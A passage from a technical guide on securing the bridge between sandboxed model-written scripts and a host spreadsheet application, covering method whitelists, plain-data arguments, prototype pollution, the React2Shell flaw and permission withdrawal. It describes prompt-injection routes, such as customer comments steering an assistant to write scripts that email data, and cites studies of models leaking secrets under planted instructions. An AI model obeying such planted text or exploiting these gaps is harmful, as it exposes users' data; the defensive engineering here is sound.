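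According to the same reference, Cloudflare's OpenAPI connector creates one method per operation and also gives every script the low-level `request` method, which can reach all of those operations. A reviewer who reads only the generated names would miss `request`, and the host has to enforce any restriction on it inside its own implementation of that method. For an interface with hundreds of operations, a generated list and a tightly limited key may be the only practical option. The spreadsheet has only five methods, so there is no reason to take that risk there.

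### The dispatcher, step by step

The full dispatcher also checks permission after it checks the arguments and before it runs the method. It logs every call. The code below works with the `startRun` function that opens the frame and its port. The `run` object holds all the host's data about one execution.

```js
class Refusal extends Error {}

const methods = new Map([
  ["readRows",   { valid: isRowRange,  allowed: canRead,   execute: readRows }],
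  ["writeCells", { valid: isCellBlock, allowed: canWrite,  execute: writeCells }],
  ["drawChart",  { valid: isChart,     allowed: canDraw,   execute: drawChart }],
  ["askModel",   { valid: isPrompt,    allowed: hasBudget, execute: askModel }],
  ["sendReport", { valid: isReport,    allowed: canSend,   execute: sendReport }]
]);

function makeDispatcher(run) {
  return async (port, message) => {
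    const { id, method, args } = message ?? {};
    const log = state => run.log.push({ id, method, args, state });
    try {
      const entry = run.methods.has(method) && methods.get(method);
      if (!entry) throw new Refusal("unknown method");
      if (!entry.valid(args)) throw new Refusal("invalid arguments");
      if (!await entry.allowed(run, args)) throw new Refusal("not permitted");
      if (!run.methods.has(method)) throw new Refusal("permission withdrawn");
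      log("started");
      const result = await entry.execute(run, args);
      log("finished");
      port.postMessage({ id, result });
    } catch (error) {
      const refused = error instanceof Refusal;
      log(refused ? "refused" : "failed");
      port.postMessage({ id, error: refused ? error.message : "the call failed" });
    }
  };
}

startRun(script, [...run.methods], makeDispatcher(run));
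```

Validation comes before the permission check because `canRead` is much easier to write if it can assume that the sheet name is a string. The host writes one log entry before the method runs and another after it. *How Code Mode works* describes the same approach in Cloudflare's library, which marks each call as executing before it starts and as applied once the result is stored. If the host crashes between the two entries, an operator can see which email may have gone out. Because the log keeps full arguments, it will contain customer comments from `askModel` prompts and needs the same protection as the customer table.

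When a method fails, the script gets only a fixed error message, because the host's own error might contain a file path or part of a database address, which the model could then read.

rst0070's *RPC from sandbox to application*, an engineer's design record, describes almost the same sequence in a product where untrusted Python hooks call back into the application. Each entry in its registry declares a name, a schema, the preconditions that apply and the function to run, and one piece of code enforces all of them. The product charges customers in credits, under rules that change often. Keeping the credit check in one place means that no hook can skip it and that nobody has to copy the rules into sandboxed code. The record gives no measurements, but the reasoning applies to any host with rules of its own.

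A host may already have a path for checking calls that the model makes directly. *Code Mode internals*, from the documentation for the agent runtime OpenClaw, describes how OpenClaw sends every call from a script through its existing path, with the same user session, approval rules and hooks as a direct call. A separate path for scripts would probably come to apply different checks over time.

### Why the table is a Map

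Keeping the functions in an ordinary object called `api` and running `api[method](args)` would make the dispatcher shorter, but it would expose more than the five functions. When an object lacks a property, JavaScript looks for it on the object's prototype, and ordinary objects inherit about a dozen properties from `Object.prototype`. A script could therefore call `valueOf`, `constructor` or `__defineSetter__` by sending its name as the method, even though nobody put it on the list.

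GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, has separate rules for two versions of this fault. *Unvalidated dynamic method call* covers a table like `api`. The inherited functions usually throw an exception when they get unexpected arguments, and an unhandled exception can stop the host. This rule has a severity of 7.5. *Unsafe dynamic method access* has a severity of 9.3 because the fault it covers can let an outsider run code. In its example, a page runs `window[message.name](message.payload)` so that its parent frame can start and stop playback. The global object `window` also contains `eval`, so a hostile parent can send the name `eval` with a program as the payload.

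Dotted names can introduce the more serious fault even in a carefully built table. If the host resolves `sheets.readRows` by looking up each property in turn, a script can request `sheets.readRows.constructor`. This resolves to JavaScript's `Function` constructor, which compiles text into a new function on the host.

A `Map` returns only the entries someone has added, provided the code uses `methods.get(name)` and never `methods[name]`. An object made with `Object.create(null)` also works because it has no prototype. GitHub also accepts an ordinary object if the host checks that the name is the object's own property and that its value is a function. That check leaves a gap because JavaScript converts property names to text. The array `["sendReport"]` passes as the name `sendReport`, but if later code checks the recipient only when `method === "sendReport"`, the comparison is false and the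 recipient goes unchecked. A `Map` doesn't convert its keys, so looking up the array finds no method.

The same care applies to any key a script chooses. If the spreadsheet looked up `recipients[to]` in an ordinary object, a recipient named `constructor` would appear to exist, because the object inherits a property with that name.

### Names compared with object references

Instead of a table of names, a host can give the script references to objects and let it call their methods. Cloudflare's Workers RPC is built this way. The script receives a stub for one object, each call on the stub runs the method on the real object in the host, and there is no global name that the script could use to reach another. Cloudflare's *Visibility and Security Model* sets out which parts of an object such a reference exposes:

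| Part of the object | Can the script use it? |
|---|---|
| method declared in the class | yes |
| getter declared in the class | yes, it can read the value |
| property set in the constructor | no |
| arrow function stored as a property | no |
| private member with a `#` prefix | no |
| property of a plain object | yes, as a copy |
| property attached to a function that the host passes | yes |

The choice between a class and a table of names matters in code review, because a class exposes each new method as soon as someone writes it, while a table exposes nothing until someone adds a line to it. If a developer adds a `deleteSheet` helper to a class that scripts can reach, scripts can call it immediately. Hiding the helper requires the `#` prefix, because TypeScript's `private` keyword disappears when the code is compiled and leaves an ordinary method behind.

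A script that holds a reference to the customer sheet calls `customers.rows(1, 200)` without naming a sheet, so it can't name the wrong one. This is Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. But a method can return more objects, and a reviewer has to follow each one to learn everything the script might reach. References suit an application where each task works on a few documents out of thousands, while for the spreadsheet, a single table of permitted methods that fits on a screen is easier to check.

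A bridge can also combine the two designs. Cloudflare's Codemode library passes the sandbox a reference to a dispatcher object whose only method, `call(name, argsJson)`, looks up the name in a table.

### Colliding names and scripts that start scripts

The spreadsheet's developers chose its five method names, but a host that also offers tools from outside servers has to convert those tools' names into valid JavaScript identifiers. Cloudflare's library replaces separators, removes other invalid characters and alters names that begin with a digit or match a reserved word. This can give two tools the same name. For example, `send-report` from one server and `send.report` from another may both become `send_report`. In a simple table keyed by name, the later tool replaces the earlier, so the model reads the description of one tool and calls the other. A hostile server could choose its names to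 cause this.

Existing libraries handle collisions differently. Since version 0.3.5 of its library, Cloudflare has rejected tools whose names collide after cleaning, although its OpenAPI connector skips duplicates. OpenClaw picks one winner, and OpenClaw's *Code Mode maintainer notes* tell developers to test that each name leads to exactly one callable tool. Rejection is the safest choice because a person then has to decide. A skipped tool simply goes missing, and a winner may depend on the order in which servers happened to load. `new Map([...])` silently keeps the last of two equal keys, so a host that collects methods from several places should add them through a function that checks first:

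```js
function addMethod(name, entry) {
  const clean = sanitise(name);
  if (methods.has(clean)) throw new Error(`Two methods are named ${clean}`);
  methods.set(clean, entry);
}
```

The list should never include the tool that runs scripts. A script that could call it would be able to start a second run with fresh permissions and a fresh call limit, and the code for that run might come from a customer's comment instead of from the model. OpenClaw removes its script-running tool from the tools scripts can call. It has to do this by identity rather than by name, because that tool and the runtime's shell tool are both named `exec`, and scripts may call the shell tool when the host's policy allows it.

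The spreadsheet could have this problem indirectly if `askModel` sent its prompt to the full assistant. A comment that said "write a script that emails this table" could then lead the assistant to write that script. `askModel` should send its prompt to a model that has no tools.

Nested runs can be safe. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around them, in which code from a model can call the model again for a smaller task. The compiler checks the new code against the permissions available at that point in the program, and the host can set a maximum depth. A host that permits nesting must likewise give a child run at most what its parent has left.

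### Tying permissions to one run

`readRows` has no argument for the document or the user. The host fills both in from the run, and so a script that works for one company can't ask for another's data. Cloudflare's *Bindings* shows the technique with a chat room. The host creates a `ChatRoom` object for each agent and attaches the room name, the bot's name and the API key to it. The agent can call only `post(text)`. It can't choose a different room or post under another name, and it never sees the key. For shared storage, Cloudflare's example adds the customer's identifier to the front of every key, so that a request for `settings` always reads that customer's settings. (A prefix is safe only where the storage treats keys as plain text. In a file system, a key that contains `../` could climb out of the customer's folder.)

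The spreadsheet's host builds its run like this:

```js
const run = {
  user: session.user,
  document: session.document,
  methods: new Set(["readRows", "writeCells", "drawChart", "askModel", "sendReport"]),
  readable: new Set(["Customers"]),
  writable: new Set(["Summary"]),
  log: []
};

const canRead = async (run, { sheet }) =>
  run.readable.has(sheet) && await userMayRead(run.user, run.document, sheet);
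```

The other methods follow the same pattern:

| Method | The script supplies | The host supplies | The host checks that |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readRows` | sheet, first and last row | document, user | both this run and this user may read the sheet |
| `writeCells` | sheet, position, values | document, user | the sheet is one this run may change |
| `drawChart` | a description of the chart | document, place on the page | the user may edit the document |
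| `askModel` | a prompt | API key, choice of model | the run has money left |
| `sendReport` | sheet, a recipient's label | the email address | this run may send this sheet to this recipient |

These checks stop two of the attacks that a whitelist alone allows. A script cannot blank the revenue column, because it may write only to `Summary`. A request for the `Salaries` sheet fails even though the host process can read that sheet.

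The host must fill in these lists from a trusted source, such as the sheet the user has open or the recipient the user picked from a menu. It can't rely on the model's explanation of what the task needs, because a planted comment may have influenced that explanation. If there is no trusted source, a sensible default is to leave `sendReport` out of the set until the user approves it.

### Withdrawing a permission

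Permissions should also expire when they are no longer needed. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that keep access to a file after the step that needed it. In its main example, an agent adding a timeout setting to one file also needs to edit a second. The paper's system, PORTICO, starts from a written contract that lists what the agent may use at first, what it may ask for and what it may never touch. When the agent asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a *handle*, a reference valid only for that file, that kind of access and that stage of the task. After the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. Only trusted events, such as a test run that PORTICO started itself, can end a stage, so the model cannot end one by saying it has finished.

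Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same handles at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks in the main comparison. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version executed every one. These results confirm that the mechanism works, although the other version was certain to allow reuse because it never withdrew access. They don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access, because the tests made the agent try.

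On 37 coding tasks, each run five times with Qwen3-Coder 30B, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permissions. When agents couldn't ask for more access, the success rate fell to 21%, so a strict starting list is workable only if there is a way to extend it. In another 42 trials on real code, agents completed 31 with withdrawal of access and all 42 without it. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too early or gave no way to renew it, and to agents that didn't ask again.

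A spreadsheet script usually lasts seconds, so the host can withdraw every method when the run ends by calling `run.methods.clear()` and closing the port. It can also withdraw a single method sooner, for instance by deleting `sendReport` from the set once the one requested report has been sent. The frame can send a message when its script finishes, but a hostile script can prevent that message, so the host also needs a time limit.

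A run can end while a call is still under way, for example while the permission check for `sendReport` is waiting for the database. The dispatcher's second `run.methods.has(method)` test catches this case. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee also depends on a fresh check immediately before the effect. If `sendReport` takes two seconds to lay out the email, it should test once more before it sends.

Withdrawal can't make a script forget. Rows that it has already read stay in the sandbox until the host destroys it.

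### Checking a script before it starts

The dispatcher checks calls one at a time as the script runs. Suppose the model writes `host.drawCharts` by mistake in the ninth line of its script. By the time the dispatcher refuses that call, earlier lines have already made a paid model call and overwritten the summary sheet. Checking the whole script before running it would have caught the mistake before either happened.

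*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, built on the programming language Scala 3. The system, TACIT, gives a script its permissions as ordinary variables, and the compiler tracks which code uses which variables. A script can request access to a folder for one block of code. If it tries to save a function that would read the folder after the block has ended, the compiler rejects the script. TACIT also puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. A script can transform this data only with functions that hold no permissions, so those functions cannot write the data to a file or send it anywhere. A restricted mode of the language forbids the usual ways around such rules, including type casts and reflection, which lets a program look up its own parts by name.

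The tests used a project containing API keys and confidential documents. Each model received 120 combinations of an ordinary task with planted instructions, and 11 requests from a user who wanted the secrets. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in response to 2 of the 11 malicious requests, and MiniMax did so for 8 of the 11 and in 3 of the 120 combinations. Writing Scala did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with Scala than with tool calls, while MiniMax scored 1.6 points lower at fixing software bugs.

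LACUNA, from the same laboratory, puts more emphasis on avoiding half-finished work. In one of its examples, a script would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the whole script before it runs, so the balance stays at 100, and the model gets the error message and tries again. On a web-research benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the scripts from DeepSeek's model, and questions needed 0.7 retries on average.

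LACUNA was less successful than an ordinary tool-calling agent on customer-service tasks, although its abstract describes the two as on par. It scored 76.0% against 90.0% with the DeepSeek model, and 29.1% against 33.2% with a smaller Gemini model. Odersky and colleagues found gains on tasks of the same kind, so early checking doesn't have to reduce success. The two studies used different models, and the model has a harder job in LACUNA because its code also has to manage the conversation.

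For JavaScript, the nearest equivalent is to run TypeScript's checker on the script with the five declarations. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals* offered this as an option. OpenClaw has since dropped it, and now warns that a call can fail after earlier ones have taken effect. TypeScript's check finds accidental mistakes but doesn't protect against an attacker, because a script can turn off checking for any value or build a method name while it runs. Scala's check is stronger, but some things can't be checked in advance, so TACIT still refuses file paths outside the permitted folder while the script is running.

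| What the script does | Type check before the start | Dispatcher during the run |
|---|---|---|
| misspells a method in its ninth line | rejects the script before anything happens | refuses the call after earlier calls took effect |
| reads `"Salaries"` without the right to | sees a valid string and accepts it | refuses |
| calls `sendReport` after the host withdrew it | accepts it | refuses |
| posts its own message to the port | may miss it in JavaScript | treats it like any other call |
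| copies customer emails to `Summary` and sends the sheet | accepts it in TypeScript; TACIT rejects it if the emails are `Classified` | allows it if each call is permitted |

The spreadsheet therefore needs its dispatcher even if it checks scripts first. The TypeScript check is still worth adding for scripts that write to several places, since it takes little work and avoids leaving the user with a half-updated sheet.

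## Passing arguments and results as plain data

The dispatcher's permission checks assume that an argument such as `sheet` is a string and that the method will later read the same string the check read. A live JavaScript object can violate both assumptions. The bridge therefore accepts only *plain data*, which means numbers, strings, booleans, `null`, lists, and records (named fields whose values are also plain data). Plain data contains no code, so reading it can't cause code to run.

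### What structured cloning copies and refuses

When a script posts a message to a port, the browser copies the message by structured cloning. *Safe passing of structured data*, the part of WHATWG's HTML standard that defines this procedure, requires the sender's side to turn the value into an inert description, from which the receiver's side builds a new value. Functions, symbols, promises and proxies (objects that intercept every access to them) cause an error, and nothing is sent. If a property has a getter, a function that runs whenever code reads the property, the getter runs on the sender's side and only the value it returns is sent. Objects also lose their class, so their methods don't arrive.

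Structured cloning still accepts more than plain data. JSON supports fewer types, as the table shows. Deno's *Deep clone objects with structuredClone* demonstrates several of these differences in runnable code.

| Value in the script | Structured cloning | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| function in a record | throws an error | drops the field |
| `undefined` in a record | keeps it | drops the field |
| `NaN`, the result of 0/0 | keeps it | writes `null` |
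| `Date` | copies it as a `Date` | writes text |
| `Map` | copies it as a `Map` | writes an empty record |
| list that contains itself | copies the loop | throws an error |
| one list used in two places | keeps one list with two references | writes the list twice |
| `CryptoKey` | copies a working key | writes an empty record |

MDN's *The structured clone algorithm* lists `CryptoKey` among the browser objects that can be cloned. Whoever holds a `CryptoKey` can use it, for example to sign or decrypt, so a host method that carelessly included one in its result would give the script that ability. Shared memory is another exception. Browsers refuse to pass it to a frame from another site, but they may allow it between a page and its own worker, and the script could then change a value after the host had checked it.

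Shared references can also hide the size of a message. Suppose a script starts with a one-item list and then, 30 times, makes a new list that holds the previous list twice. Structured cloning sends only 31 short lists, but host code that walks through the result, perhaps to log it, visits 2³⁰ items, more than a billion. JSON writes every copy out in full, so the length of the text shows the true size.

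For these reasons, the spreadsheet sends arguments as JSON text inside the message, which takes one change to the stub:

```js
port.postMessage({ id: lastId, method, args: JSON.stringify(args) });
```

OpenClaw likewise passes values between its sandbox and its host through a narrow JSON adapter. JSON can lose information without raising an error. If a script averages the ratings of a region with no customers, it computes 0/0, the host receives `null`, and the user sees a blank cell instead of an error. Dates have to be sent as text, such as `"2026-12-05"`.

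### Attacks that need a live object

Some sandboxes run the script in the host's own engine and pass its objects straight to host functions. There, a script could make this call:

```js
let reads = 0;
host.writeCells({
  get sheet() { return ++reads < 3 ? "Summary" : "Customers"; },
  start: "A1",
  values: [[""]]
});
```

Agent code can pass an object whose `sheet` getter returns `"Summary"` on the first two reads and the name of the customer table on the third. If the host receives that object directly, the validator and the permission check each read `"Summary"`, but the method then reads the third value and writes to the customer table. If the object crosses the bridge as JSON, `JSON.stringify` reads the getter once inside the sandbox, so the host receives only `"Summary"`.

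Promises create a similar vulnerability. When JavaScript code awaits an object that has a `then` method, the runtime calls that method. A host function that awaited such an object from the script would therefore run the script's code partway through its own work. Plain data prevents this because a field named `then` cannot hold a function.

Passing live objects from the host to a script is also dangerous. If the two share an engine, the script may be able to follow a host object's `constructor` property to the function that compiles text into host code. Confusion between host and sandbox objects led Figma to change engines. Plain data gives the script no reference to follow into the host, but the values can still be wrong or hostile, so the host has to check them.

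### Checking a call to `writeCells`

The function below turns the text of a `writeCells` call into arguments the host can use. It takes five steps, with the least demanding first, so that the host does as little work as possible on a bad message.

```js
const isText = (value, max) => typeof value === "string" && value.length <= max;
const isCell = value => value === null || typeof value === "boolean"
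  || Number.isFinite(value) || isText(value, 5_000);
const hasExactly = (value, names) => value !== null && typeof value === "object"
  && Object.keys(value).length === names.length
  && names.every(name => Object.hasOwn(value, name));

function readCellBlock(text) {
  // 1. Size limit
  if (!isText(text, 200_000)) throw new Refusal("arguments missing or too long");
  // 2. Parse
  let raw;
  try { raw = JSON.parse(text); } catch { throw new Refusal("arguments are not JSON"); }
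  // 3. Schema
  if (!hasExactly(raw, ["sheet", "start", "values"]))
    throw new Refusal("expected exactly sheet, start and values");
  const { sheet, start, values } = raw;
  if (!isText(sheet, 100)) throw new Refusal("sheet must be a short string");
  if (!isText(start, 7) || !/^[A-Z]{1,2}[1-9][0-9]*$/.test(start))
    throw new Refusal("start must be a cell such as A1");
  if (!Array.isArray(values) || !values.every(row => Array.isArray(row) && row.every(isCell)))
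    throw new Refusal("values must be a list of rows, each a list of cells");
  // 4. Ranges (a full version checks the last column too)
  const lastRow = Number(start.replace(/[A-Z]/g, "")) + values.length - 1;
  const cells = values.reduce((sum, row) => sum + row.length, 0);
  if (lastRow > 10_000 || cells > 5_000) throw new Refusal("the block does not fit");
  // 5. Fresh copy
  return { sheet, start, values: values.map(row => [...row]) };
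}
```

The whole 200-row customer table is roughly 48,000 characters, at 60 tokens a row and about four characters a token. A size limit of 200,000 characters allows legitimate calls about four times as large.

A **schema** describes the shape, types and limits of an argument. This one has a fixed depth of three levels, with a record containing a list of rows and each row containing a list of cells. `readCellBlock` rejects a list where a cell should be. Without a fixed depth, 200,000 characters could hold brackets nested 100,000 deep, and a function that called itself for each level could exhaust the host's call stack.

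A value can have the right type but still be outside the usable range. JSON has no notation for infinity, but `JSON.parse` turns `1e999` into `Infinity`, so `isCell` checks that numbers are finite. Rows and total cells have separate limits because either limit alone would allow a very large block.

Here are four calls and their outcomes:

| Arguments | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `{"sheet":"Summary", "start":"A1", "values":[["Late delivery"],["Rude support"]]}` | accepted |
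| `{"sheet":"Summary", "start":"A1", "values":[["Late delivery"]], "document":"other-company"}` | refused: unknown field |
| `{"sheet":"Summary", "start":"A1", "values":[{"region":"North","count":12}]}` | refused: the row is a record, not a list |
| `{"sheet":"Summary", "start":"A10000", "values":[["North"],["South"]]}` | refused: the second row would be row 10,001 |

A model could easily make the call with the record by mistake, since the example script stores its chart data in that shape. The call with the extra `document` field is more serious. The host fills in the document itself, and a developer might do that with `{ document: run.document, ...args }`. In JavaScript, a later property overwrites an earlier one with the same name, so the script's `document` would replace the host's. Forbidding unknown fields prevents this even if the developer gets the order wrong.

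A method must still handle accepted text carefully. For example, `writeCells` stores a string beginning with `=` as text so that it isn't executed as a formula.

Most teams would write the schema with a library. Pawar (2026), in *Weaponizing And Defending The React Flight Protocol*, recommends Zod or Valibot and advises using the parsing function that returns errors instead of throwing them, since a thrown error can expose internal details in the reply. In Zod, `z.strictObject` is more useful here than `z.object` because it rejects unknown fields instead of silently discarding them, so the model gets an error showing that it called the method incorrectly.

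Pawar also wants validation to come before everything else, including logging, and wants it to cover the whole argument before any code picks out single fields. The dispatcher needs these changes to comply:

```js
const { id, method, args: text } = message ?? {};
if (!Number.isInteger(id) || !isText(method, 50)) return;
let args;                        // stays empty until the checks pass
// ...find the entry as before, then:
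args = entry.read(text);         // replaces the test of entry.valid
```

The log now records that a malformed call took place, but not its arguments. Reading `id` and `method` from the message first is safe because structured cloning has already removed any getters.

### Prototype pollution

The last step of `readCellBlock` copies three fields by name. A general-purpose copy would be shorter, but it can bring in a field that the validator never checked. This can happen because JavaScript code can use the special property name `__proto__` to read or replace an object's prototype, the object from which it inherits properties.

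```js
const raw = JSON.parse('{"sheet": "Summary", "__proto__": {"approved": true}}');
Object.keys(raw);                       // ["sheet", "__proto__"]
const copy = Object.assign({}, raw);
Object.keys(copy);                      // ["sheet"]
copy.approved;                          // true
```

Here, `JSON.parse` correctly creates an ordinary field with a dangerous name, as structured cloning would. `Object.assign` then sets that field by ordinary assignment, which replaces the copy's prototype. A validator that checks only an object's own fields would find just `sheet`, but a later test of `copy.approved` would succeed.

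Hammer's *Prototype Poisoning* describes how this affected the web framework hapi and its validation library, joi. Engineers at Lob reported that data could get past joi undetected. When hapi validated the parsed data directly, joi rejected the strange field, so fewer joi users were exposed than it first seemed. The data got through only if a developer had copied it with something like `Object.assign` at one of two points where hapi let developers process requests before validation. The trick therefore works only if the copy comes before the check, and `readCellBlock` checks before it copies.

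Hammer's case affects a single object, whereas prototype *pollution* affects the whole program. Many applications merge nested settings into defaults with a function that walks through both records. If that function follows `__proto__` in the incoming data, it writes to the prototype that ordinary objects share. Every ordinary object in the host might then appear to have `approved: true`, including the records of other users' runs.

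`writeCells` refuses unknown fields and is safe from both. `drawChart` is harder to protect because the script chooses the column names in its data rows, so no schema can list them. The host can copy these rows into objects made with `Object.create(null)`, which, as PortSwigger explains, inherit nothing. For hosts that accept free-form records everywhere, Hammer's remedy was to parse the text at full speed, search it for the dangerous name, and inspect the parsed object only if the name appears. OWASP's *Prototype Pollution Prevention Cheat Sheet* adds that Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, has a start-up option that removes `__proto__`. It treats this as an extra layer of defence because code can also reach a prototype through `constructor.prototype`.

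### React2Shell, a decoder that rebuilt live references

In December 2025, a flaw in React, a widely used library for web interfaces, showed the risk of a decoder that does more than produce data. React lets code in the browser call functions on the server, much as a script calls a host. The calls travel in a format called Flight, which looks partly like JSON but, as Pawar points out, carries behavior as well as data. A string that begins with a dollar sign can make the decoder fetch another part of the message, follow a path of property names into it, or create a promise or a callable function.

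Pawar traces the flaw to a two-line loop that followed those paths without checking that each property belonged to the object itself and not to its prototype. A client could therefore choose a path that led out of its own data and into JavaScript's built-in functions, one of which compiles text into code. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) classifies the cause as unsafe deserialisation, the rebuilding of objects from untrusted input without adequate checks.

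React (2025) rated the flaw, CVE-2025-55182, at 10.0, the highest possible severity. An attacker needed no account, and an application that defined no server functions could still be vulnerable if it supported server components, which use the same decoder. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an unmodified application made from the standard Next.js template was exploitable. It counted more than 968,000 React and Next.js instances online but did not count how many ran a vulnerable version.

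In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, warned that many supposed exploits worked only if a developer had deliberately exposed a dangerous function. The real exploit worked without one, so the list of callable functions gave no protection. A bridge with a perfect whitelist would have the same weakness if its decoder could run code before the dispatcher looked up the method.

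Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November, and React released a fix on 3 December in versions 19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1. A working exploit was public about 30 hours later, and Microsoft detected attacks from 5 December. The fix makes the decoder check that each property in a path belongs to the object itself. Pawar considers the fix correct but thinks it was a design mistake to let network messages specify property paths at all, which the patch still allows.

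Researchers testing the patch soon found two more faults in the decoding of requests. On 11 December, React (2025) disclosed that one kind of request could send the decoder into an endless loop and another could leak source code. In React's example of the leak, a server function inserts the argument `name` into a greeting. If the client sends a reference to a server function instead of a name, JavaScript converts that function to text, and the reply contains its source, including a password written in the code. Checking that `name` was a string before any code used or logged it would have prevented this leak. The first fix for the endless loop was incomplete, so React's users had to upgrade again.

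A bridge can reach the same design in small steps. JSON has no date type, so a team might agree that `{"$date": "2026-12-05"}` stands for a date, which is harmless because the decoder can only produce a date. If someone then adds `{"$ref": "sheets.Customers.rows"}`, the script can choose the path that the decoder follows through the host's objects.

### Passing functions and objects by reference

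Some systems deliberately let live references cross the boundary. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) describes a library that extends Workers RPC's approach to browsers and ordinary web servers. If one side passes a function, the other receives a stub, and calling the stub sends a message back to run the function where it was created. Objects of specially marked classes work the same way. Each side keeps a numbered table of what it has shared and never reuses a number during a connection. Unlike in React's decoder, a reference in a message can only point to an entry that the other side has put in its table.

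With references, a host could report progress on a long `askModel` call by calling a function that the script supplied. A login method can check a key once and return a session object that the client can't forge, so later calls don't need the key. A client can also pass the result of one call to the next before that result arrives, so a chain of calls takes one round trip. On a connection with a 50 ms round trip, five chained calls would take 50 ms instead of 250 ms. The spreadsheet would gain almost nothing from chaining calls this way, because its messages stay inside the browser and the script must read the rows before it can write the prompt.

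In exchange, the host has more to check. Cloudflare warns that Cap'n Web doesn't check types at runtime, and suggests using Zod. An unchecked argument can do more harm here than with plain data. If `sendReport` tested an email address with `to.endsWith("@ourcompany.com")`, a script could pass an object with its own `endsWith` method. The test would then call back into the sandbox and get a promise, which JavaScript treats as true, so the test would pass.

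A callback also gives the script control in the middle of a host operation. The script can make further calls before the first has finished, or never return, so the host needs a time limit for every callback and must not leave its own data half-changed while it waits. The host also has to limit how many references a run can hold and cancel them all when the run ends. This extra work is reasonable between two programs that cooperate closely, but plain data is the better default for a ten-line script that nobody has reviewed.

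### Handles for objects that must stay on the host

Some objects can't become plain data. Pydantic met this problem when it had agents collect prices from web pages with scripts running in Monty. The host could send each parsed HTML element as text and parse it again whenever the script called a method on it. But reopening a browser page for each call would have been too slow or disruptive, so the host kept the open page in a table and gave the script a record with the page's address, title, HTML and an identifying number. When the script requested navigation to another address, the host used the number to find the open page.

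The number is an *opaque handle*, a value that only the host that issued it can interpret. Pydantic's example gets it from Python's `id()` function, which in standard Python returns the object's memory address, and the whole program shares one table. This is good enough for a demonstration, but on a server with many users, a script that could submit a different number might reach another user's page. Memory addresses are also useful to anyone trying to attack the host process.

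The spreadsheet might need a handle for a large query result that a script reads in portions. The host can keep such objects in a table that belongs to the run:

```js
function addHandle(run, kind, object) {
  const handle = crypto.randomUUID();
  run.handles.set(handle, { kind, object });   // run.handles is a Map
  return handle;
}

function useHandle(run, kind, handle) {
  const entry = run.handles.get(handle);
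  if (entry?.kind !== kind) throw new Refusal("unknown handle");
  return entry.object;
}
```

Each run's separate table prevents most misuse of handles from other runs, because it doesn't contain them. The handles are also random because, if they were 1, 2 and 3, an old script that the model had copied from an earlier conversation could use handle 3 and silently get the wrong object. If a developer later moved all the handles into one shared table by mistake, a script would still have to guess 122 random bits to use another run's handle. The `kind` field stops a script from using a query result where a method expects a chart.

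The host should clear the handle table when the run ends. It should also repeat its permission checks each time a script uses a handle, because the user may have lost access since the last check. It should return the same error whether a handle has expired, belongs to another session, or never existed. OpenClaw refuses to let one session resume another's paused run, but the error differs from the one for an expired run, which reveals that the paused run exists.

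### Returning results and errors

Replies need as much care as arguments, because everything in them enters the sandbox. Posting the host's `Error` object is the simplest way to report a failure, but it exposes the functions and files that were running at the time, because structured cloning copies the error's stack trace. A browser test in Mozilla's source code, published on Searchfox, requires the copied trace to equal the original. The dispatcher therefore sends a string instead of the `Error` object. OpenClaw similarly turns each host error into a plain error that the script can catch inside the sandbox.

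A single fixed message can be too vague to act on, so a host might add a few codes of its own, such as `try_later` for a busy service. The host shouldn't repeat the script's input in the message, because that input may include a customer's comment with planted instructions.

Successful results should contain only what the task needs. Pawar gives the example of a React server component that fetches a whole user record and passes all of it, including the password hash, to a component in the browser. The complaint report needs three of the customer table's seven columns:

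```js
const columns = ["region", "rating", "comment"];
const trimRow = row => Object.fromEntries(columns.map(name => [name, row[name]]));
```

With this in place, the script can't copy the 200 email addresses to the summary sheet and mail them, because it never receives them. A column that someone adds later is excluded by default, as with the whitelist of methods. The host, not the script, must specify which columns are allowed, as it does with the other permissions.

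Results also need a size limit, and the script must be able to detect when a result has been truncated. If `readRows` returned only the first 100 rows with no sign that more existed, the script would count the unhappy customers in half the table and draw a convincing but wrong chart. A reply such as `{ rows, more: true }` lets the script request the rest.

Text from the sandbox remains untrusted even after validation. The host can check that a chart title is a string of fewer than 100 characters, but not that it is harmless. If the host inserts the title into its page as HTML, markup in the title can run code with the host's full access, bypassing the sandbox. Assigning the title to `textContent` instead displays the characters without interpreting them as HTML. The page where operators read the log also shows text from scripts, so it needs the same treatment.

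Language models have no equivalent of `textContent`. OpenClaw wraps text from the network in a marker that identifies it as untrusted, and keeps the marker on even after the text passes through a script. The marker may make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but it can't guarantee that. OpenClaw also gives a script no new permissions when it continues after a failed call. In the spreadsheet, a customer's comment can pass through `askModel` into `themes`, then into the summary sheet, and weeks later to an assistant that someone asks about the sheet. The host should keep the marker with the text at each step, and give any script the assistant then writes no more access than other scripts get.

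## Running declarative specs in a fixed interpreter instead of eval

The example script counts the unhappy customers itself and passes `drawChart` the finished bars, so the chart doesn't update when the sheet changes. To keep the chart current, the host has to repeat the filtering and arithmetic after every change, long after the script has ended. The script therefore has to give the host a *spec*, a plain-data description of the chart that includes a filter and a formula.

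Suppose the user asks for a live chart of revenue from unhappy customers in each region, with 20% sales tax added and accounts under 1,000 left out. It is tempting to let the script send both expressions as strings of JavaScript:

```js
// in the script
await host.drawChart({ type: "bar", sheet: "Customers", x: "region",
  filter: "row.rating <= 2 && row.revenue >= 1000", y: "row.revenue * 1.2" });

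// in the host: a mistake
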